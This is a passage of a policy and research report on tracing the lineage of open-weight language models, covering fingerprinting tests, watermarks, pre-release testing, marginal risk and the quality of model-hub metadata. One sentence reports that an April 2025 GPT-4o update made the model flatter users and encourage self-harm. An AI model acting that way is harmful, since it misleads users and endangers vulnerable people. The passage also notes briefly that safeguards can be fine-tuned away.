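Most of these tests show that two models are related, but not how. Zhu and colleagues count two separate fine-tunes of Llama 2 as dependent, just like a parent and its child. That may be enough for a licence dispute over Llama 2, but the freelancer who made Heron-Letters needs to distinguish models made from hers from those that others fine-tuned independently from Heron-8B.

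*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how hard it is to infer lineage from a model's predictions. Its fingerprint consists of the 20 most likely next tokens for each of 250 fixed prompts, read from a late layer of the model. Wu, Zhao and Chen calibrated it on 32 models with documented relationships, so that a tester can see what a given score usually means. Five of these were reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made from Qwen and Llama models. Out of 33 candidates, the fingerprint ranked the true base model first in only one of the five cases and second in the other four. In those four, a close relative came first, such as another model fine-tuned from the same base.

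The calibration also showed that high similarity can come from shared training data alone, without any inherited weights. Models that shared all their training data but no weights had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases. Wu and colleagues recommend using the fingerprint to narrow a list of candidates, not to prove a particular history.

Ogawa and colleagues try to determine which model descends from which. Their method requires a service that reports the probability a model assigns to a given text, but no access to the weights. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later descendants inherit the increase. The method looks for a candidate parent that differs from the suspect model only in lacking one task that the suspect was trained on.

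Suppose someone fine-tunes Heron-Letters on translation, and a tester wants to find the new model's parent. She measures how the average log-probability changes from each candidate to the new model, then takes the largest increase and subtracts either the second-largest increase or the largest decrease, whichever is bigger. With invented numbers:

| Candidate parent | Translation | Letters | Summaries | Score |
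|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-Letters (the true parent) | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Heron-8B (the grandparent) | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A fine-tune of Heron-Letters on summaries (a sibling) | +0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

An algorithm then chooses the family tree with the highest total score. It identified the correct parent for 74% of models when the tester had the actual fine-tuning examples, and for 56% when the tester had only similar ones. A simpler baseline that compared outputs scored 62% and 51% in the same two cases. But these were families of seven or nine models, and the tester knew the original ancestor and every task involved, which is much more than an investigator would know about an anonymous upload.

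### Three billion comparisons

A test can work well on a few hundred pairs and still fail on a whole hub. The reported error rates measure different things.

| Test | What the tester needs | Tested on | True links found | False links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Both models' weights, same design | 210 pairs | All 69 | Tester chooses the rate |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers, plus control models | Over 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported links |
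| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probabilities or answers, plus ordered training data | 41 derivatives | 35 at *p* ≤ 10⁻⁸ | Tester chooses the rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers, plus the source model | 770 pairs | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |

Testing 1,000 candidate parents against the 3 million models on Hugging Face would take 3 billion tests. A test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 3,000 false links. This might be acceptable for a map of the hub, because if 2 million models descended from one of the candidates, false links would make up only about 0.15% of the total. For licence enforcement, it would mean thousands of false accusations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be 30 million false links, an average of ten per model.

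The exact tests can address this with a stricter threshold. Requiring a p-value below 10⁻¹² reduces the expected number of false links in 3 billion tests to 0.003. The related pairs that Zhu and colleagues publish in detail have p-values far below that threshold, so the test would still link all of them. This isn't possible for tests without exact p-values. The Stemma benchmark contains 672 unrelated pairs, so a single false link would be an error rate of 0.15%, and the benchmark cannot show whether a stricter setting would reach one in a million. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against using a score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

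The amount of computation required is a separate problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes lineage inference across a whole hub as desirable but out of reach with current methods and infrastructure. Comparing two models takes little computation, but 3 million models form about 4.5 trillion pairs, and new models arrive every day.

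Bin Adil and Aamir offer a partial solution. Their tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes from selected positions in a model's files and compares the sample with a database of well-known base models. The full files of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 15 gigabytes. If all 3 million models were that large, the samples would total roughly 600 terabytes and the full files 45,000. Configuration files list each model's dimensions, so the tool can also use them to rule out many pairs before comparing weights. It can return no verdict when the evidence is weak, which is sensible for a system that might assign a lineage to thousands of other people's models.

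### Merges, distillation and concealment

Casper and colleagues list four further limits of lineage inference: merged models, distillation between models of different designs, how much each parent contributed, and deliberate concealment. Researchers have made more progress on some of these than on others.

Inferring lineage from weights is most convincing for merges. In a simple merge, each new weight is a weighted average of the parents' weights. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent, 0.60 in the other and 0.32 in the merged model, the recipe was 70% of the first and 30% of the second. It could not be a coincidence if thousands of weights fit the same recipe. Bin Adil and Aamir use this relationship on their samples. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates came within 0.011 of the true proportions. The method only works if the parents are in the database. Family-tree methods that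 allow only one parent, such as the one by Ogawa and colleagues, leave merges out.

The same calculation measures how much each parent contributed to the weights, but not which abilities it contributed. A parent that supplied 30% of a merge may have supplied nearly all of its ability to write malware, or none of it, and finding out requires testing the models' behaviour.

Distillation is harder to trace, because no weights pass from teacher to student. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent by definition. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a score for related weights that, in its benchmarks, perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from distilled and unrelated models. This result is correct if lineage means inherited weights, but it does not help a developer enforce a licence that restricts distillation.

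Tests of outputs can detect some of the resemblance between teacher and student. But Wu and colleagues found that two models may answer alike because one imitated the other or because both learned from the same text. If the student's maker denies the distillation, similar answers alone will not show whether it happened. Stronger evidence would have to come from training logs or from records of the student's maker querying the teacher.

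Deliberate concealment is the limit that matters most for harmful models. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that the suspect model's maker has not altered it to defeat their tests. Zhu and colleagues designed their second test for less cooperative makers, and it still found the link between models after they retrained individual layers from scratch. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that they cannot list every possible alteration, so they cannot guarantee that the test would always work.

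Hiding ancestry may also make a model perform worse. In the experiments by Kuditipudi and colleagues, the three derivatives with the weakest signals had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. But nobody had made those models to evade a test, so we can learn little from them about what a skilled person could achieve. A positive result from an exact test is strong evidence of shared ancestry, but the test may miss ancestry that someone has hidden.

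### Marking models before release

A developer can prepare for these problems by adding a watermark, a feature planted in a model to identify it later. Some watermarks change how the model selects words, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. Users of an open-weight model can turn this off because they control the software that selects the words. Other methods train the model to respond in a distinctive way to certain inputs, or add a faint pattern to the weights, so that the mark is copied along with the model file.

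Unlike tests of natural inheritance, watermarks can distinguish copies that are otherwise identical. A company that gives each customer a differently marked copy can find out which copy leaked. Mensch described the leaked Miqu file as watermarked but did not say whether the mark had helped to identify the source.

Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for attributing content can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, which are ordinary ways of making a derivative. The hobbyist could erase a watermark from Heron-Letters by making his 4-bit copy, without knowing it was there. Watermarks also can't help trace models that developers have already released without them, and adding one means altering a model that may otherwise be finished.

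Developers give little sign of using provenance techniques such as watermarks. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, and of several image and video generators often used for deepfakes, and found no mention of such techniques. Some developers may keep their watermarks secret because a public mark is easier to remove. But outsiders cannot look for a mark they don't know about, so independent investigators still have to rely on the traces left by ordinary training.

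## Two views of what a release decision should rest on

Bills of materials and lineage tests could help Heron Labs find out what others have made from Heron-8B, but only after the company has published the weights. People disagree about whether that is too late. Some want developers to base the release decision on tests done beforehand, because they cannot take a model back afterwards. Others want restrictions to be based on evidence of actual harm, and see tracing as a way to collect that evidence.

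The two sides are closer than their public argument suggests. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a dispute between Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more American open models, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who favours more caution. Both companies have commercial interests in the outcome. But Amodei (2026) writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weights models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Nvidia and 31 other companies and organisations signed a statement in July 2026 against premature restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories also accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that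 modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### The argument from lost visibility

Casper and colleagues set out the reasons for acting before release in detail:

1. Users can switch off any safety tool that runs outside the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests.
2. They can also change the weights to remove the model's own refusals. People have already fine-tuned thousands of text models for this purpose, and enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards in any model.
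3. Nobody can recall the copies. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.
4. The developer generally cannot see what people do with their copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules.
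5. Researchers therefore struggle to measure how a model spreads and what effects it has, which makes it harder to study the risks or find a good place to intervene.

If all this is true, the developer has most control just before release. Testing the model as published is not enough, because other people will modify it. Heron Labs would have to fine-tune Heron-8B to comply with harmful requests and then test what the modified version could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers of open-weight models do such additional testing before any release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, chosen for each model according to its demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting.

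The fourth premise is the weakest. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that some people run open models through dedicated hosting services, whose operators know which models their customers use and could help developers monitor misuse. Some visibility therefore remains after release, but a careful criminal can avoid it by running the model on his own computer.

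Casper and colleagues warn that closed models can also cause harm, for example by concentrating power, and they do not conclude that developers should keep powerful models closed. They include tracing among the safeguards they want to improve. Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and Henderson co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which became a standard reference for people who want evidence of harm first.

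### What developers report

In the survey where Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques, they also covered four other safeguards. For the language models, they took the most downloaded model family from each of ten organisations. These organisations had the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 among those that had released a language model that year. The other six models were image and video generators.

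| Safeguard | Language models reporting it (of 10) | Image and video generators reporting it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing deliberately modified versions | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarks or other provenance techniques | 0 | 0 |

The only model with reported tests of modified versions was gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published a separate paper on harmful fine-tuning.

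Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. The silence is still some evidence that most did not run these tests, because a developer with a reassuring result would have good reason to publish it, although one with an alarming result might keep it private. A mention also does not show that a safeguard works. Developers mention data selection for six language models, but for two of these they give it three sentences or fewer, and for some they describe later safety training rather than filtering of the original training text. The survey is more than a year old, but it suggests that many of the most popular open models were released without public evidence of what a modified version could do.

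### How well tests predict use

Even if Heron Labs ran thorough tests, the results could be wrong in either direction.

Tests could underestimate the danger because testers cannot try everything that users will. Fine-tuning attacks can vary in their data, length and settings, and safeguards that survive one attack may fail against another. Casper and colleagues note that most research on resistance to tampering covers only fine-tuning, although merging, pruning and quantization can also weaken safeguards. Users can also give a model information it lacks. In one experiment, a model trained to know nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers supplied a relevant textbook or paper. Even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, getting past that resistance may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

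Tests could also overestimate the danger, because a harmful act requires a motive, and often skills, money and materials, as well as a capable model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the gap between tests and practice with a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Because the example is about a useful tool failing, it cannot show how well tests predict misuse, but it does show how much performance can change outside the test.

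Hospitals could discover the problem because they saw which patients developed sepsis. A developer whose model runs on other people's laptops rarely gets such feedback. Without seeing how people use open models, nobody can find out which pre-release tests predict harm. Supporters of testing therefore also need some tracing of real use to improve their tests.

Until they have it, a negative result is easier to act on than a positive one. If a skilled team with a realistic budget cannot modify Heron-8B to help with a dangerous task, the company has good reason to think most users can't do it yet. If the team succeeds, the company knows the harm is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether people could do the same with another model.

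### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A simplified formula for one kind of misuse is:

marginal risk ≈ *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

Here *N* is the number of people who attempt it, *p*₁ is their chance of success with the new model, *p*₀ is their chance without it, and *H* is the harm from each success. If 1,000 people attempt a fraud and the model raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, ten more frauds will succeed. A pre-release test can help estimate *p*₁ − *p*₀, but it gives little information about *N*.

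The answer also depends on which models a release is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Compared with the closed model, the release looks worrying, because users could get almost the same ability without OpenAI's monitoring. But other leading open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well, so the release seems to have added little to what people could already download.

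The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that comparing each model with the latest alternatives can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose the fraud success rate is 2%, and a rule blocks any release that raises it by more than one percentage point. If eight releases in a row each raised the rate by half a point, it would triple to 6% without any developer breaking the rule. Comparing every release with a fixed starting point would avoid this.

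Kapoor and colleagues developed marginal risk into a six-step analysis. The analyst identifies the threat, the risk without open models, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily new defences could reduce that added risk, and the remaining uncertainties. They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. They add that the incomplete studies are insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk to society, though this does not make them wrong.

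Kapoor and colleagues also carried out two preliminary analyses, with opposite results. One was of sexual images made without the subject's consent. These were a problem before open image generators, and people had used a bot on Telegram to make more than 100,000 of them. But open models could be fine-tuned to depict a specific person, and they made it much easier for people without technical skills to produce such images. The researchers judged the added risk considerable. Because many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, the researchers thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, and they supported action against the distribution of versions tailored for this purpose.

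They judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption needs rechecking, because the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

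Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not a complete basis for release decisions. It cannot weigh added risks against added benefits or account for risks that nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also uses marginal risk, but warns that a comparison at release does not show how much harm could follow.

### Monitoring before restricting

Kapoor and colleagues recommended that policymakers consider further measures once researchers had reduced the uncertainty about misuse, partly through "improved tracing of downstream model usage". The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) considered restricting open weights, monitoring them or simply promoting openness, and recommended monitoring in its advice to the White House that July. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, or to rule them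 out for the future, and argued that a ban would prevent people from collecting the evidence they needed.

Under NTIA's plan, the government would choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as a model's ability to act on its surroundings, and others would be social, such as how widely people had adopted a system. If the indicators crossed their thresholds and the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, the government could restrict access to the model's weights or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

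Supporters of this approach have since put more emphasis on preparing society for misuse. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want to make resilience central to managing AI risks, and plan to measure specific benefits and harms. If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, hospitals and power companies need better defences whatever Heron Labs decides.

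NTIA's plan leaves the US government little time to act. NTIA recognised that a capability may be impossible to remove once an open model has it, so restrictions work best before release. It therefore proposed watching closed models for early warnings and measuring the "policymaking runway", the time before open models catch up. By the UK estimate, the runway for cyber capabilities is now four to seven months. In that time, the US government would have to notice the new capability, agree that it crossed a threshold and implement a response. NTIA said in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

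NTIA's approach also relies on tests, because the early warnings would come mainly from testing closed models. The remaining disagreement is about how much a test result can justify before anyone has observed harm.

### When harmful users leave no record

A lack of observed harm is reassuring only if investigators would probably have noticed any harm that occurred. If they notice 5% of the cases in which someone uses an open model for a certain crime, there is still about a 5% chance that they will miss all of the first 58. If they notice half of the cases, the chance that they will miss all of the first five is only about 3%. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence of harm therefore needs to estimate how much harm goes unnoticed.

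That estimate will differ by type of harm. Victims report scams, and abusive images turn up on platforms, so investigators can count some cases even if they can't identify the model. Someone planning a biological attack might leave no evidence before carrying it out. Monitoring is therefore a better guide for common harms with visible victims, while pre-release tests matter more for rare and catastrophic harms, where waiting for the first case would be reckless.

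Evidence of benefits is incomplete too. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the size of open models' economic benefits was largely undocumented. Download counts cannot show whether a closed model would have served people as well.

Staged release could provide some evidence before the decision becomes permanent. Heron Labs could offer Heron-8B through its own servers, watch how people use and fine-tune it, and publish the weights later. But someone planning a crime could wait for the weights. Other partial forms of release are less practical. One would give users encrypted weights that work only with inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems of this kind can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while Heron-8B has 8 billion.

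### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement about testing and monitoring, and about bills of materials and inferred lineage, depends on factual questions:

- How complete are the records that uploaders provide? If most derivatives correctly name their parents, hubs already have much of what monitoring needs. If not, someone must infer the missing links.
- Do the records survive when developers build a model into an application, or use a dataset for training? If they don't, a complete map of a hub would still leave out most of the places where people could benefit or suffer.
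- Can the records show which derivatives are harmful? A link to Heron-8B looks the same whether the derivative writes business letters or malware.
- How much use can anyone see after download? The less they can see, the stronger the case for deciding before release, and the harder it is to check the tests behind that decision.
- Would legal duties or platform rules improve the records, including those of people with something to hide?

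## How much reuse do declared records capture?

Uploaders on Hugging Face declare a great deal of reuse, but mostly the first step away from a well-known model. Records of longer chains are less complete, because one blank or mistaken entry can hide everything below it. The records also vary in how much other information they contain.

### Wide families with few generations

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the 1.86 million models that were public at the time of their snapshot. They downloaded each model's metadata and card from the hub and linked the model to any parent named in its tags, which produced a collection of family trees.

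The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members. The base model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. The other 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes. If the developers of those two had left the parent field blank, the tree would have shown 16 derivatives instead of 146.

Across the whole hub, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links, so about one model in ten was a declared fine-tune of another. In 40,922 of these cases (21%), the parent was itself a declared fine-tune, and in 10,965 (6%), the grandparent was too.

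The families are much wider than they are deep. The same data contain 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, which are models fine-tuned from the same parent. Each pair has two members, so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings (2 × 119,795,843 ÷ 191,072). The average is this high because a few very popular parents have thousands of children each. However, some chains that include other kinds of derivative run to nearly 40 generations.

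Gaps in the records probably exaggerate this wide, shallow shape. If 70% of uploaders name the right parent, independently of each other, a chain of three links will be complete only 34% of the time (0.7³). The hobbyist's mistake had a similar effect because it made a grandchild of Heron-8B appear to be its child. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that they could include only relationships that someone had logged. They also had to treat different sizes of the same model, such as the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, as separate families.

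### What changes from parent to child

To see what derivatives inherit, Laufer and colleagues turned each model's metadata into a list of words, weighted rare words more heavily, and measured how much the lists overlapped. Models in the same family overlapped much more than random pairs. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, because fine-tuning tends to change the same metadata entries in the same way. For example, derivatives list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. A program that searched for a missing parent by matching metadata would therefore tend to find the right family but might well pick a sibling.

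Licences also differed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 inheritances, or about 48,000 cases. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes followed that order, which runs broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement and forbids some uses, such as generating pornography. When derivatives of Gemma models change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't forbid particular uses.

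Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than to obey the parent's licence. Carelessness could produce a similar pattern, since Apache 2.0 and MIT make up over 60% of the licences that uploaders report, and someone filling in a form quickly may pick a familiar one. Either way, the derivative's card doesn't mention Google's terms. A reader would have to follow the parent link to find them, so a card that omits the parent can also hide a legal obligation.

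A derivative model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated. This is a loss for readers who want to know why someone made a model or where it fails. But automation may improve tracing, because fine-tuning software can record the name of the model it loaded without relying on anyone's memory.

Only 67% of the models in the snapshot had a card. Nearly every model in a family tree had one, but that is almost true by definition, since uploaders name the parent model in the card. A derivative without a card is likely to look like an unrelated model.

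### Which derivatives people download

A family tree treats all models equally, regardless of how often they are downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* adds download counts from Hugging Face's internal records for June 2020 to August 2025. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 were less than half of the models on the hub but accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

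The hub's metadata often omits how a model was made, so the researchers hired annotators to determine this for 2,875 models, drawn from the 200 most downloaded each week. The annotators consulted cards, papers and code repositories, and recorded a model as a derivative only if it had inherited another model's weights. Their records are probably more reliable than uploaders' tags, but cover only very popular models, which received about half of all downloads.

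In this sample, 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models made by continued pretraining (further training on a large, general body of data) and 4% to quantized models. If no model is counted twice, these three types of derivative received 41% of downloads. Quantized models' share rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, so their five-year average of 4% understates their 2025 share.

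The share of downloads that went to derivatives of derivatives is less clear. For models changed a second time, the researchers report shares of 7% for further pretraining, 5% for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (methods such as LoRA) and 4% for ordinary fine-tuning. These add up to 16%, but the researchers report a total of 7% for models with two or more rounds of changes. Some models may be counted under several methods. With either total, most downloads of popular models were of base models or models derived directly from them.

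The publishers of popular models have changed as well. Companies' models received 69% of the sample's downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while the share for individual users' models rose from 17% to 39%. Some publishers are intermediaries that repackage other people's models to work with particular programs or hardware. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the last year of the data.

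That concentration makes declared records easier to improve. It is difficult to get millions of uploaders to name the right parent, but more than a fifth of those recent downloads would be covered if just three organisations did so.

### What a download count measures

A download is a request for a model's files. The researchers counted at most one per user per day, but a program can still fetch the same model every day without anyone using it. Their example is vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its software tests. To reduce this noise, they base many of their results on downloads in the first year after a model's creation. This removes a lot of automatic traffic, but it must also remove some real use of older models.

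Download counts can also be too low. If Quill had 10,000 customers, the hub would still record only one download, by Quill's maker, while a student who tried the model on five different days would add five downloads.

The history could include only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data, so a model that gained 50,000 downloads before its owner deleted it would be missing from their figures. This omission matters little for a study of market shares, but a lot for anyone interested in models that people took down because of complaints.

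Analysts must also decide which developer to credit for a download. They can credit a download of Heron-Letters to the freelancer who made it or to Heron Labs, whose base model, Heron-8B, it contains. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses both methods for different purposes. Crediting the base model's developer gives a better idea of how far Heron-8B has spread, but only if the parent links are right.

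The researchers recommend the data for studying broad trends and relative popularity, and call download counts proxies for real usage. Even a perfectly accurate download count would not include what people did with the files.

### An average score of 54 out of 100

Family trees show the links that uploaders declared. To find out how much else uploaders declared, Erfan and colleagues started with records for 2.9 million models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on them. That is far fewer than the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, probably because the hub's public counter covers only the past 30 days.

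Each of the generator's five categories follows the same formula:

points for a category = maximum points × (fields filled ÷ fields in the category)

The penalties depend on which fields are empty. A record loses 10% of its total if two or three fields that the generator treats as critical are missing, and 20% if four or more are. It loses another 5% if five or more merely important fields are missing. The average results almost reproduce the average score:

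| Category | Average share filled | Maximum points | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% | 20 | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 40% | 20 | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 81.75% | 20 | 16.4 |
| Model card | 19.51% | 30 | 5.9 |
| External references | 68.02% | 10 | 6.8 |
| Total before penalties | | 100 | 57.0 |

A 5% penalty would lower 57.0 to 54.2. The actual average was 54.31, so it seems most models lost the 5% and few lost more.

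The average score of 54 overstates how complete the records are. Every model gets 20 points before its uploader has documented anything, because the generator fills in the required fields itself. These are the name and version of the CycloneDX format, a serial number and the version of the record. Scores in the study ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, so a typical model scored less than eight points above the worst one.

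The model-card category is more informative because it depends on what people wrote. The generator found training datasets for 39% of models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. People download these models regularly, so other models on the hub may well have worse documentation.

The generator probably caused some of the blanks. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, though cards for well-known models often have a section about it. This suggests that the program could not extract the information, and the figure of 19.51% may understate what a patient human reader would find. An earlier generator also had trouble with the hub's documentation. D’Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, tested theirs on 312 models and reported incomplete metadata and cards that followed no standard layout.

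Filled fields can be as misleading as empty ones. Nearly every record had a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211, or 0.22%, had more than placeholder text. The others still count as filled in the score. A false statement would also earn full points, because the generator checks whether a field has content but cannot check that content against the model.

OWASP presents the score as a measure of how well a model is documented. The parent model is not one of the scored fields, so no one can use the score to choose models with a traceable history.

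### Parents named in the text

A model's card can identify its parent in the text even when the parent field is empty. For example, a reader can tell the parent from "I trained this on top of Heron-8B", and a simple program can find the name.

Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, measured how often this works using HuggingBench, a set of tests built from a December 2024 copy of Hugging Face's records. In one test, a program must name the parent of a given derivative. The best method in the original study, TransE, uses only the links between models, datasets and other items on the hub, not the text of the cards. It represents each item as a point, and "fine-tuned from" as a fixed step between points. Taking that step from a derivative should lead to a point near its parent.

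Podstawski's alternative needed no training. It collected the model names in the derivative's card and ranked them in the order they appeared. The dataset omits the metadata block at the top of each card, including any parent field, so the program had only the ordinary text.

The test scores each method by mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 point for a model if it lists the right parent first and ¼ if it lists it fourth, and these points are averaged over all 2,055 test cases. Reading the card scored 0.542 and TransE scored 0.549. When Podstawski put the names from the card first and used TransE to rank everything else, the score rose to 0.831.

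The two methods scored almost the same but failed on different models, which is why combining them helped so much. The card named the right parent in 54.3% of cases, almost always as the first model mentioned. When the card did not name the parent, the program could not identify it. TransE ranked the right parent first in only 44% of cases but could make a reasonable guess for many of the others.

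These results are encouraging for models whose uploaders forgot to fill in the parent field. They are weaker evidence about models with no declared parent in general, because every test case came from a link in the hub's records, and people who declare a parent may also be more likely to mention it in their text. The test also treated the hub's record as the correct answer, so if it had included the hobbyist's copy, a program would have scored a point for answering Heron-8B.

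Podstawski also found that combining good records can introduce errors. HuggingBench includes a separate test of recommending models to users, with files that describe the same items but number them differently. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model, is number 17166 in one file and 366541 in another. Programs that matched the files by number gave it the details of an unrelated application. In two of the four sets of files, none of the 25,080 items had matching numbers. All the files had passed routine checks for missing or duplicate entries, and only a comparison of names revealed the mistake. A registry that combined bills of materials from thousands of firms would face the same risk, which is a good reason to match components by file hash.

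### Better labels for known links

A model card may also name a parent without stating whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized copy. Ajibode and colleagues developed a method, Semantic Fingerprinting (SemFin), to predict missing relationship labels, licences and a few other fields.

SemFin uses the configuration file and repository tags that most language models on the hub already have. It takes the names of the settings, known as keys, from the configuration file and ignores their values. For example, a quantized model often has a key that its parent lacks, for the number of bits per weight. The researchers trained classifiers to associate patterns of keys and tags with each label, then applied them to models whose labels were missing.

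The study started with 317,133 language models from January 2025. A search for words such as "lora", "merged" or "4bit" in configuration files, tags and names identified the reuse method for 150,044 of them (47%). These served as training examples for predicting the method of the other 167,089. Only 41% of the models had a stated licence.

The number of chains whose reuse methods they could follow rose from 31,795 to 131,788 after the predictions. Their abstract describes this as an expansion of 75.9%, but the number more than quadrupled, an increase of 314%. The figure of 75.9% is the share of the final total that had been hidden:

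(131,788 − 31,795) ÷ 131,788 = 75.9%

The number of chains that could be traced by licence also rose, from 60,965 to 131,356, so 53.6% of the final total had been hidden.

This describes known links much better, but it does not discover unknown parents, because the researchers took the parent links from configuration files and cards before making any predictions. SemFin could correctly label the hobbyist's upload as quantized but would leave it attached to the wrong parent, Heron-8B.

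The parent links were a harder problem. Ajibode and colleagues found some text identifying a starting model for 93% of their sample, but much of it was useless to anyone else. Configuration files often recorded a folder on the uploader's own machine, such as `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x`. That example is from a repository called bigscience-bloomz-560m-bnb-4bit-smashed, so a person can guess the parent from the name, but a program following the recorded address would not find it. After removing entries like this and parents outside their sample, the researchers had 150,951 usable pairs of parent and child.

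Another reason for caution is that the predictions apply to models without the telltale words used to label the training examples, so accuracy on the labelled models may not carry over. Children kept an average of 98% of their parents' configuration keys, and in 31% of pairs the keys were identical, so only the tags could distinguish those models. SemFin's best result, 97.7% accuracy, was for predicting the model's architecture type, which every configuration file in the sample already stated.

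The starting data may also be incomplete. The researchers' snapshot of the hub had 1,048,575 entries, exactly the number of rows that fit below a header in an Excel sheet. The copy Podstawski audited, from a month earlier, had 1.2 million models, so a spreadsheet may have cut off the rest. The researchers then excluded the half of their entries that had no task label, so their results describe the better-documented part of the hub. The excluded models averaged 168 downloads, compared with 2,168 for the ones they kept.

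Filling in the missing licences with predictions raised the proportion of licence patterns containing an incompatibility only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. This suggests that the missing licences don't distort the overall pattern much, but predicted licences still need particular care because a classifier can predict only what an uploader would probably have chosen. If the freelancer had published Heron-Letters without a licence, a prediction of "Apache 2.0" would not give anyone permission to use it.

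### How people trace lineage in practice

Developers may not fill these gaps themselves, because most don't trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent, according to a survey in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026). The survey covered 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, whose public code on GitHub loads models from the hub. Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers said they traced lineage further than the parent.

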